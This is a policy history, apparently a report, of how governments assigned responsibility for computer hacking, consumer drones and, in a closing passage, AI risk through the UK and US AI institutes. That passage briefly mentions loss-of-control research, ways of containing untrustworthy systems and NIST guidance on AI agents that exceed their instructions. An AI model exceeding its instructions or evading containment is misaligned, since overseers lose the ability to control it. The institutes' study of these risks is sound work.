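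The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) recognised that terrorists and criminals could break into computers, whereas the 1977 directive on communications had covered only the threat from foreign adversaries. Reagan made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with power to approve standards for them. The government would only encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies that had sensitive systems.

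Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, did not want the National Security Agency (NSA), which spied on foreigners, to have any part in Americans' daily lives. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which he championed, gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of writing security rules for unclassified federal computers. Congress had good reason to be wary of NSA, which had spent the previous decade trying to restrict the encryption that private companies needed. But the act separated the government's best computer specialists, who worked at NSA, from the civilian systems that were most exposed, and the Bureau had far fewer specialists of its own.

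The film also helped bring about criminal law. Members of Congress watched clips from it in committee hearings, and in 1984 they passed the first federal provisions against hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended them and is still the main American law against hacking. In 1988 Britain's House of Lords, then its highest court, upheld the acquittal of two men who had got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, because the forgery law they were charged under didn't cover what they had done. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

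### Seventy-five cents

In August 1986 the accounting records for a computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the laboratory's computers, investigated. He thought an error of thousands of dollars would have had a simple cause, but such a small one puzzled him. Somebody had added a user account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, part of NSA, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers.

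Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder continue and watched him. They attached printers to the incoming lines to record everything he typed, because a recording program inside the computer might have given them away. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes him as patient but not especially brilliant. He had used a flaw in a popular text editor to become a system manager, with control of the whole machine. From Berkeley he crossed into a network of unclassified military computers and tried common account names and passwords such as "guest" on about 450 machines. He got into more than 30 and searched them for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", the air defence command. He once entered a computer controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll thought the intruder could have seriously injured a patient.

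The victims mostly failed to notice. Of the hundreds of attempted logins, only five sites contacted Berkeley to report one.

Stoll telephoned the FBI, and an agent asked how much money he had lost. As Stoll told the story in C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), he answered 75 cents and was told "Go away kid." The agent advised him to change the password and disconnect the intruder, which would have kept the intruder out of Berkeley but left him free to continue elsewhere.

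Other agencies were no more helpful at first. The local district attorney obtained warrants while everyone still assumed the intruder was a student, but the trail soon led out of California. The CIA wanted the laboratory to keep investigating but gave it no money. The NSA followed the case closely but told Stoll nothing. Most officials agreed the break-ins were serious, but a common response was, "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." The laboratory had no budget for the investigation and was often tempted to drop it.

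Each agency had part of what it needed to own the case. The FBI had agents and national powers, but it judged computer crimes by how much money was lost. NSA understood computers better than anyone, but it was not responsible for a physics laboratory. No agency had to decide whether the case as a whole deserved an investigation, so the decision fell to an astronomer.

The trail led from Berkeley to a nearby telephone connection, then to a defence contractor in Virginia whose modems let the intruder dial out around the country, and finally to West Germany. The German technicians needed a longer call to find the intruder's telephone. Stoll's girlfriend suggested a trap, so he filled some files with invented memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians traced him to Hanover. About three months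 later, a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for documents that the invented files had offered.

When Stoll gave the FBI this letter in April 1987, the bureau found that the writer had connections to Eastern European governments and began an investigation at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. The break-ins were now a spy case, and catching spies was already the FBI's job. The 1986 Act had also given its agents a clearer crime to investigate. In March 1989 a West German official announced the arrests of three hackers accused of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviets. One of them, the programmer Markus Hess, had broken into computers at Berkeley. A German court convicted them the next year and gave them suspended sentences.

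The FBI had a reason to ask about money, since an agency that investigated every tiny loss would have no time for large ones. Hess also found little that wasn't already public. But the FBI couldn't use the size of the loss to distinguish a prank from espionage, because both looked the same until somebody had spent months watching.

### The Morris worm

Stoll ended his May 1988 article by calling for a central clearinghouse to collect reports of security flaws and distribute reliable fixes. On 2 November that year, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, showed why the internet needed one when he released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It got in through known flaws and guessed passwords, and Morris apparently meant it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy, but an administrator could block it by faking a positive result.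 Morris therefore programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the computers slowed to a crawl.

The worm infected up to 6,000 computers, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Specialists at universities analyzed it and removed it from most sites within two days, though no official body had that job. The GAO found that there was "no lead agency or organization responsible for Internet-wide management", and that security rested mainly with each computer's owner.

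The Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks, and the Energy Department started its own in February 1989. The Carnegie Mellon centre did much of what Stoll had wanted. It took reports, studied flaws and warned people about them, but it couldn't make anyone repair a computer. In July 1989 a GAO official, Jack Brock, told a House subcommittee that the lack of central control over security was still a problem. In May 2000, after the "ILOVEYOU" virus had spread worldwide by email, Brock returned to Congress to ask for better alerts and coordination (Brock, 2000, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*).

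Morris was easier to prosecute because the 1986 Act was already in force. A jury convicted him in 1990, and he received probation, community service and a fine. He had lost control of the worm, and it stopped because people who understood it happened to be available and willing to help.

### Protecting the government first

In June 1997 the Pentagon tested its defences in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. About 25 NSA specialists posed as a hostile country's hackers and used only tools that anyone could download. Within days they had penetrated military networks, including those of the command responsible for the Pacific, and many of the people they attacked did not notice. A few months later two California teenagers and an Israeli friend broke into military computers, and officials at first suspected Iraq.

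President Clinton's directive on critical infrastructure, PDD-63, followed on 22 May 1998. It covered services such as electricity, banking and water, most of which private companies ran. Each industry got a federal department to work with, and companies were supposed to exchange warnings through centres they set up themselves. Clinton wanted the country to be able to protect these services by 2003, but companies' participation was voluntary.

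The military moved faster to protect its own networks. In 2008 an infected flash drive, plugged into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East, put a spying program on both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon needed about 14 months to clean them. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010 under the director of NSA. It defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, but it is not responsible for protecting civilian ones, such as a hospital's.

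Civilian agencies did less despite having more warning. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, had criticised the agency's computer security for years. In late 2014 the inspector general suggested shutting down some systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but the agency kept them running. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people. The files included details of debts, drug use and foreign friends, which a spy service could use for blackmail.

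Congress responded that December with a law to encourage companies and government to share information about attacks. In November 2018, 29 years after GAO had found that there was no lead agency, it turned an office of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, but it can mostly only advise private companies. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, an intelligence agency, two years earlier. In effect, Parliament accepted the arrangement that Brooks had talked Congress out of, in which an intelligence agency's specialists advise hospitals and businesses.

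### The stolen NSA tools

The NSA searches for flaws in software because it can use them to break into foreign computers. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone becomes safer, including the people it wants to spy on. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw until somebody else finds or steals it.

EternalBlue, an NSA tool, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen its tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the next month.

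On 12 May 2017 a ransomware worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for about ten dollars to learn more, and found that copies of the worm shut themselves down when they got a reply. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

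The NotPetya attack in June did more damage. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but its victims couldn't recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

NSA bears some responsibility, but it is easy to overstate. Microsoft released a patch two months before WannaCry, and many of the victims hadn't installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords to move between machines, so it would have spread within some companies without EternalBlue. NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed, but that percentage is not very reassuring, because one flaw that gives access to most of the world's Windows computers can matter more than a hundred obscure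 ones.

In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which software flaws to keep secret. Officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, who speak for businesses, now take part alongside the intelligence agencies. The decisions aren't published, so outsiders can't check whether the system would have disclosed the flaw behind EternalBlue sooner.

### Export rules for hacking tools

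Some private companies sell intrusion software. Gamma, a British-German firm, and Hacking Team, an Italian one, sold governments software for secretly reading a suspect's messages, and researchers found such software on the devices of dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to require licences to export such products.

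The agreement defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either to extract data or to change how a program runs. This definition covers both spyware and the sample attack that a researcher writes to prove to a manufacturer that a flaw is real. The negotiators tried to spare researchers by controlling only the systems and knowledge used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but a researcher's explanation of a flaw could count as such knowledge.

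In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the Wassenaar export controls on intrusion software. Read broadly, the draft might have required an American company to get a licence before its engineers could send colleagues in Frankfurt an analysis of an attack on their office. Security firms and researchers objected in more than 200 public comments, and Commerce withdrew the draft. The American government then took technical experts to the Wassenaar negotiations, and in December 2017 the members exempted work to report software flaws and respond to attacks. Commerce issued its revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

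The delay probably did less harm than the first draft would have. Commerce published the draft and listened to people who knew the work. NSA had listened to the cryptographers only after its threats caused a row. Meanwhile the spyware trade continued, but governments found they could act against particular sellers. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permission in 2016, and in November 2021 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware.

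### The position in 2026

In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Private firms did not generally have to tell the government about such attacks, so officials couldn't say how many there were or warn the next victims.

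A March 2022 law was supposed to change this. Once CISA issues the detailed rule, companies in critical industries must report a serious incident to it within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA's draft of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many of them complained about the cost and about having to report the same attack to several regulators. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and postponed the rule to May 2026. Even on that timetable, the reporting duty would begin more than four years after Congress approved it.

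The information-sharing law of 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025. It had protected companies from lawsuits when they shared technical details of attacks, such as the address an intruder had connected from. Congress revived it in November until January 2026, then extended it to the end of September 2026. A company deciding whether to join a sharing scheme can't be sure its legal protection will last the year.

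CISA shrank from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400 in 2025 and had no Senate-confirmed director that year. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of a board that investigated major attacks while they were studying Salt Typhoon's break-ins at the phone companies. The Trump administration argued that CISA had strayed from its mission, especially in its work on election disinformation, and that states and companies should do more for themselves. A smaller agency might do its main job better, but the cuts also reached people who helped local governments and utilities, which have few specialists of their own.

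### Costly, but seldom deadly

The best defence of this record is that computer attacks have cost a lot of money but killed few people. If so, it may have been reasonable to let companies absorb the losses, buy insurance and improve gradually. Heavy rules in the 1990s might also have slowed the growth of the internet, which has been worth far more than thieves have stolen through it.

The evidence on deaths mostly supports this view. Researchers who examined English hospitals after WannaCry found no detectable rise in mortality. But in 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before had contributed to the death of a patient who had waited a long time for a test result. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 older patients over about five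 years. The number is uncertain because such patients are often very ill already, but it is probably better than a count of death certificates, since doctors are unlikely to record ransomware on them.

A low death toll also depends on what attackers choose to do. Criminals want payment, and killing people attracts police. States have shown they could do worse. Hackers cut off the electricity of about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. If those hackers have held back for fear of retaliation, American military power has protected water companies more than their own security has. AI that carries out part of an attack may give similar abilities to people who fear retaliation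 less.

The argument is therefore strong for theft but fairly weak for sabotage, because decades of small losses don't show how the same systems would cope with an enemy trying to break them.

### The five dates

| Stage | Event | Years since demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | April 1967: Ware explains in public how intruders could get in | n/a |
| First official recognition | October 1967: the Pentagon sets up its task force | 0.5 |
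| First dedicated rule or body | September 1984: Reagan's directive | 17 |
| First enforced binding rule | 1989: prosecutors charge Morris under the 1986 Act | 22 |
| First serious misuse | 1986: Hess breaks into military computers | 19 |

Counting Ware's paper as the demonstration is generous, because he described the methods and did not break into anything. The demonstration could instead be dated to the summer of 1983, when police and reporters discovered that a group of Milwaukee teenagers, the 414s, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. By that date, the directive took one year instead of 17, and the Pentagon recognised the danger 16 years before the public saw it. The third row also leaves out the rules the Pentagon wrote in the 1970s for its own classified computers.

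The binding rule in the table applies to intruders. Rules and help for the owners of private computers came much later. Banks, hospitals and power companies became subject to security rules for their industries from about 2000 onwards, but Ware's businessman had no national agency to turn to until 2018, 51 years after the paper. The first law requiring companies across all the critical industries to report break-ins to CISA passed in 2022, and it does not require them to prevent break-ins.

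## Drones, 2004 to 2026: air safety rules first, powers to stop attacks later

A company under attack from hackers could at least defend its own network, even if no agency would help. A football club could do almost nothing about a strange drone over its stadium, and until December 2025 American city police could do little more. Laws that protected airliners and private conversations restricted them both. Air-safety officials wrote rules for small drones within about three years of the first popular models going on sale, but those rules mostly affected people who meant no harm.

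### Warnings before the drones were on sale

In August 2003 a model aeroplane weighing about five kilograms flew itself from Newfoundland to Ireland on less than a gallon of fuel. Maynard Hill, a retired engineer, built it with friends to set a record. Others were already thinking about how such aircraft could be misused. GAO reported in January 2004 that cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft were a growing threat because they were cheap and accurate. That June Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms-control researcher, argued that terrorists could build small attack drones from hobby parts, and that air defences designed for full-sized planes would struggle to detect them.

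A 2008 RAND study, by contrast, rated drones a niche threat, since most attackers could do more damage more easily by other means, such as a car bomb. This was reasonable at the time, because flying a model aircraft took practice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had bought remote-controlled helicopters and crashed them in tests.

Consumer drones removed most of that difficulty. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom for under $700. It used satellite positioning to hover in place when the pilot let go of the controls, so a beginner could fly it the day they bought it. Attacking from the air had previously required an air force or a pilot willing to die, but a drone pilot could stand a few streets away, beyond the target's fences and guards.

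That September an activist from Germany's Pirate Party flew a small drone up to Chancellor Angela Merkel at a campaign rally in Dresden, and it crashed on the stage in front of her. He was protesting against surveillance and the drone carried nothing dangerous, but her bodyguards hadn't stopped it.

### Rules for people who follow rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required special permission for commercial drone flights since 2007. In February 2012 Congress ordered it to open American airspace to civilian drones, including commercial ones, by September 2015. The same law barred the FAA from writing new rules for model aircraft that people flew as a hobby, which left it little power over the people who would soon buy Phantoms.

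Early on 26 January 2015, an off-duty employee of an American intelligence agency, who had been drinking, lost control of a friend's DJI Phantom drone, and it crashed on the White House lawn. A Secret Service officer saw it arrive, but the radar there, designed for larger aircraft, did not detect it. Within days DJI announced a software update to stop its drones from flying over central Washington.

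Officials required drone registration eleven months after the White House landing, which was only one of their reasons. Pilots had reported more than 650 drone sightings by early August 2015, up from 238 in all of 2014, though many were not close calls. The FAA also expected people to give many more drones as Christmas presents. From December 2015, anyone with a drone heavier than 250 grams had to register for $5 and mark the drone with a registration number. In 2017 a court struck down the requirement for hobbyists because of the 2012 ban on new FAA rules for model aircraft, and Congress restored the requirement seven months later.

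The commercial rule took effect in August 2016. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for pay, normally in daylight, within sight and below 400 feet. Rules requiring drones to identify themselves remotely took longer. Under remote identification, a drone broadcasts its serial number, its position and usually its operator's position. The FAA published the final remote identification rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it in March 2024, after a six-month postponement because pilots were having trouble getting the equipment.

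Owners had registered over 791,000 drones by October 2024, according to Senate testimony by Hardee and Torphy (2025) of the Justice Department and the FBI. A registration number helps police find a careless owner after a drone injures someone. Remote identification is more useful because it can lead police to the pilot during the flight. Neither does much to stop a determined attacker, who has no reason to register or broadcast the drone's identity.

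### The law against touching a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down may be the same crime as sabotaging an airliner, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Gentler methods raised other legal problems. Reading the signals between a drone and its pilot might breach the Wiretap Act, which protects the contents of communications, or the Pen-Trap Statute, which protects information about them, such as who is calling whom. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) adds that taking over a drone's controls could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Robert Morris for his worm. Jamming could also interfere with satellite signals.

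The FBI knew of the danger by 2011, when it arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to fly model jets packed with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Undercover agents supplied the explosives, which were harmless, and a judge sentenced Ferdaus to 17 years in prison. Hardee and Torphy quote the FBI director's 2016 warning to Congress that drones "will be used to facilitate an attack in the United States".

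By then Islamic State was using drones in Iraq. In October 2016 one of its drones, fitted with a hidden bomb, killed two Kurdish fighters who had picked it up to examine it. During the battle for Mosul, which lasted until July 2017, the group's pilots dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from consumer drones. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said that on the worst day there were about 70 drones in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

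Congress gave the Pentagon power to protect some of its own bases from drones in December 2016. In October 2018 the Preventing Emerging Threats Act gave similar powers to the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Their staff could now track, seize or destroy a threatening drone at a protected place, such as a federal prison or a major public event, without breaking the laws on aircraft sabotage and wiretapping. Officials had cited Islamic State when they asked for these powers. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives had exploded near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a speech.

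The Justice Department then took until April 2020, 18 months after the act, to tell its agencies how to use the powers (Police Magazine, 2020). Everyone else still lacked the act's legal protection. In August 2020, four federal agencies advised companies and local governments to consult a lawyer before buying counter-drone equipment, according to Security Magazine's *DOJ, FAA, DHS, FCC issue advisory on use of technology*.

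### Why armies moved faster

American soldiers in Iraq were carrying rifle-shaped drone jammers by 2016, two years before the FBI had legal authority to use anything similar in the United States. Islamic State's drone attacks declined after 2017, though the group's loss of Mosul and its workshops probably contributed more to the decline than the jammers did.

Ukraine adapted much faster and on a far larger scale. Both sides used shop-bought drones for scouting when Russia invaded in February 2022. By 2024 Ukraine was building well over a million small drones a year and had made drone units a separate branch of its armed forces. Cost forced much of the change. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars, while the Iranian-designed drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities cost tens of thousands. Ukraine could not afford to shoot them all down with missiles, so it developed interceptor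 drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Its units order equipment from an online marketplace that offers thousands of competing systems and took most of three years to build, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026).

A wartime army can fire at enemy aircraft without a change to the criminal code, and few airliners fly over the front line. An army unit that buys a bad jammer also finds out the same week, whereas a police force might own one for ten years without meeting a real attacker. And armies can accept damage that a city can't. CSIS points out that anything shot down over a full stadium may fall on the crowd, and that a jammer there has to work among the signals of tens of thousands of phones.

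In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 days, and the military did not shoot them down. The armed forces had been fighting drones abroad for years, but American law allowed them to shoot down drones near domestic bases only if the threat was imminent, and officials worried about the danger to airliners and people on the ground. This suggests that the law and the base's surroundings limited the response more than any lack of skill did.

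Experience of fighting drones abroad didn't protect every outpost either. On 28 January 2024 an Iran-backed militia's drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Early accounts differed on whether the defenders had mistaken the drone for a returning American one or had never seen it. The militia's drone was a purpose-built weapon, not a consumer drone. The attack added to the pressure on the Pentagon. That September, the Pentagon made defending its bases against small drones the next goal of Replicator, its programme for fielding new equipment within two years, though this did not help police in the United States.

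### Gatwick and after

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. Each time the airport prepared to reopen, someone reported another drone. The runway stayed shut for most of 33 hours, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police arrested a local couple who were not involved, and later paid them £200,000.

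Detectives never found a drone or a pilot. The police concluded that there had been illegal flights, but their chief constable accepted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones. So the incident may have been smaller than it seemed. It disrupted passengers and airlines just as much, because an airport has to close if it can't tell whether a drone is dangerous.

The Gatwick closure changed British policy. Ministers had banned drones within one kilometre of an airport the summer before, and in March 2019 they extended the zone to roughly five. Registration and an online test, both already planned, became compulsory that November. The government had also been working since before the closure on a law that let police search people for drones and order pilots to land them, but it did not pass until April 2021. British police already had an advantage over American police, because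 a 1997 act let senior officers authorise interference with property or radio signals to prevent serious crime.

Britain introduced remote identification later than the United States. Drones with an official class mark have had to broadcast identification signals since January 2026, and others are exempt until January 2028 (Blake, 2026, *‘Nuisance drones’ are in the UK government’s crosshairs*). In November 2026 the government announced a London trial, costing nearly £2 million, to let police pick up these signals from further away. The Department for Transport's *New digital number plates to help police crackdown on criminal drone use* (2026) mentions a drone that an aircraft had encountered near Heathrow the month before and another that disrupted an Arsenal match.

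In 2025 reported drone sightings closed airports across northern Europe. Copenhagen's airport shut for nearly four hours on 22 September, and Oslo's for about three the same night. Smaller Danish airports followed that week. Munich stopped flights on the nights of 2 and 3 October, stranding thousands of passengers, and Brussels and Liège closed their airports temporarily in November. Denmark's prime minister called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure to date. Many officials suspected Russia, which denied it. Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible, and some sightings may not have been drones at all.

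European governments reacted within weeks. Five days after the second Munich closure, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let federal police shoot drones down. The European Commission proposed a shared drone defence for the continent, to be completed by the end of 2027. These measures were a response to the airport closures and also to the night of 9 September, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and NATO aircraft shot some of them down.

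On 4 August 2026, a drone appeared near the runway at Leipzig/Halle, one of Europe's busiest cargo airports. It carried a bomb that failed to explode because its detonator was faulty, according to The National's *UK police to get new technology to track drones near airports* (2026). German counter-terrorism officers called it a hybrid attack, a term for hostile acts that stop short of open war.

### Twelve extensions

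The American powers of 2018 were due to expire in October 2022. According to MeriTalk, the Justice and Homeland Security departments asked a Senate committee that July to renew them and to give powers to state and local police too. Congress instead extended the old act 12 times without changing it. One extension, in November 2023, lasted eleven weeks. Managers are unlikely to hire and train a team for powers that may soon expire, and Willoughby (2025) complained in Senate testimony for Homeland Security that the repeated extensions made it hard to fund new programmes.

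Federal teams could not meet the demand. Hardee and Torphy report that the FBI had protected 73 of more than 240,000 eligible events by July 2025. At those 73 events, it detected 1,210 drones flying illegally, located 377 of the pilots and tried to stop 173 of the drones. Federal prisons recorded 23 drone incursions and sightings in 2018 and 479 in 2024. Between those years, the prisons installed detection equipment at 64 sites, so part of the rise must come from better counting. But gangs were flying in drugs, phones and weapons, and inmates had died of overdoses.

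In late 2024 people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones at night. Daskal (2025), who was deputy homeland security adviser at the time, later told senators that the reports brought the subject to prominence. Officials eventually attributed most of the sightings to lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill to give local police new powers against drones, objecting that Congress was rushing to expand surveillance, and Congress instead extended the existing powers again.

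Caution was reasonable because the 2018 act let officials intercept a drone's communications without a warrant, and badly run equipment can endanger the aircraft it is meant to protect. In March 2025, counter-drone testing near Washington's Reagan National Airport set off false collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. These are strong arguments against giving jammers to every police force. They apply much less to detecting drones with a camera or radar, but the legality of police doing that was also uncertain for years. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) blames the Justice Department for the uncertainty because, in the law firm's view, it published a cursory analysis and then refused to clarify it.

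On 30 September 2025 even the federal powers lapsed as the government headed into a shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025). The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, renewed the federal powers until September 2031. It also gave trained state and local police and prison officers the power to bring drones down, nearly three and a half years after the departments had asked for it.

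Trump's signing statement, reprinted in The Droning Company's *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law* (2025), justified the change by citing the major events the United States would host over the next three years, starting with the men's football World Cup in June 2026. No attack on American soil had prompted the change. The White House landing, Gatwick and New Jersey had all come as surprises, and attention faded after each. The World Cup had a fixed date, and every host city's governor and police chief knew they would be blamed if something went wrong.

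### The World Cup

The law passed in time, but the rules for using it took effect only on 1 July, almost three weeks after the opening match. By that day the FBI had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies to help cover 78 matches in 11 American cities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until the rules took effect, these officers worked as temporary federal agents under FBI supervision. On 12 June the acting attorney general told prosecutors not to charge untrained local officers who only detected drones, and admitted that delays in starting the training were partly to blame. The Justice Department's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) limited this leniency to acts before 1 December 2026.

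The money moved faster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded $250 million to the host states 25 days after applications closed.

Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones near the venues and that federal officers seized over 700. Nobody attacked a match. CSIS found that few of the drones seized by early July had malicious pilots, and that the most likely offenders were hobbyists wanting pictures. The tournament therefore showed that officers could find large numbers of careless pilots, but it gave much less evidence of how they would cope with someone who had prepared for them. Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide how to respond. On 16 June prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial-arts event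 at the White House.

The grants come to roughly $360,000 for each of the 700 seizures. That overstates the cost of stopping a drone, since the equipment remains and the visible security probably kept other drones away. But the grants don't cover upkeep after September 2028, and CSIS doubts whether states such as Missouri, which received $14.2 million in equipment, will keep it running.

### Powers and prices at the end of 2026

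Detecting drones lawfully is now fairly easy in the United States. On 24 November 2026, a week before the prosecutors' leniency was due to end, the Justice Department published a legal opinion that using cameras, microphones, infrared sensors and radar to detect drones generally does not violate the Wiretap Act or the Pen-Trap Statute. Radio receivers are also mostly acceptable, but IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026) notes that intercepting some transmissions needs a separate legal assessment. The FBI offers police a free online certificate in drone detection.

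Police must meet more requirements to stop a drone. An officer must complete a two-week residential course in Alabama, choose equipment from an approved list, tell the FAA within five minutes of switching the equipment on and report any action within 48 hours. A police force also needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the airwaves, for any device that transmits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the mobile phone industry has asked the FCC to reconsider its view of what counts as jamming. Places on the course are scarce. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Charles Werner, whose non-profit supports public-safety drone programmes, as saying that police will have to keep retraining, and perhaps buying new equipment, as drones change.

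Private owners still can't bring a drone down. The operator of a power station or a stadium has to rely on a trained officer being nearby. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* requires the attorney general to report whether local police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how to extend those powers to its owners.

Drones have so far killed very few people in the United States, and no drone attack on an American crowd is known to have succeeded. One man went to prison for dropping explosives from a drone to terrorise a former girlfriend, and agents stopped several larger plots before anyone flew a drone. The long delay in granting counter-drone powers looks tolerable on this record, but the record seems partly due to luck. The bomb at Leipzig/Halle failed because its detonator was faulty, not because anyone used counter-drone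 powers.

### The five dates

The figures in brackets are years since the Dresden rally.

| Stage | Air safety | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | September 2013: a cheap drone reaches Merkel at a rally | The same |
| First official recognition | 2007: FAA restricts commercial drones (6 before) | January 2004: GAO's report (nearly 10 before) |
| First dedicated rule or body | February 2012: Congress orders integration (more than 1 before) | December 2016: Pentagon's powers over its bases (3) |
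| First enforced binding rule | December 2015: registration (2) | October 2018: powers for Justice and Homeland Security (5); local police from July 2026 (13) |
| First serious harm or misuse | No fatal collision known in the United States | October 2016: Islamic State's drone kills two Kurdish fighters (3) |

The demonstration date is debatable. Using Hill's transatlantic model aircraft would put it in 2003 and add ten years to every lag. Dresden seems the better choice, because the 2003 aircraft took a team of enthusiasts to build, while by 2013 people could buy a drone ready-made.

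The entries for binding rules differ in that registration imposes a duty on the public, while the 2018 act lifts prohibitions on government officers. Flying a bomb into a crowd was already a crime, but police were not allowed to intervene before it happened, and only Congress could give them permission.

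## AI misuse and misalignment: who has taken responsibility since 2023

American police needed a new law before they could bring down a drone, but they can already arrest someone who uses a chatbot for fraud. Fraud, hacking and building a biological weapon are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. When capable chatbots appeared, governments mainly lacked people who could tell them what the systems could do. In November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to find out.

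A body can have the mandate, staff, money and legal power to take responsibility for AI misuse but have only some of these for dealing with AI systems that act on their own, so each risk needs a separate assessment. The wording of the mandates is a good place to start because it shows which danger officials had in mind.

### Two institutes and their new names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. The institute's work is broader than the announcement suggested, and the research agenda it published three months later also covered loss of control, alignment and ways of containing a system that may be untrustworthy.

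The institute has more than 100 technical staff and spends about £66 million a year. It has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies voluntarily let it test their systems before release, and they can release them whatever it finds.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples did not include loss of control, which few officials would have called demonstrable at the time. The center's parent agency, NIST, had already drafted guidance for AI companies on managing misuse, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST first published comparable guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions in October 2026.

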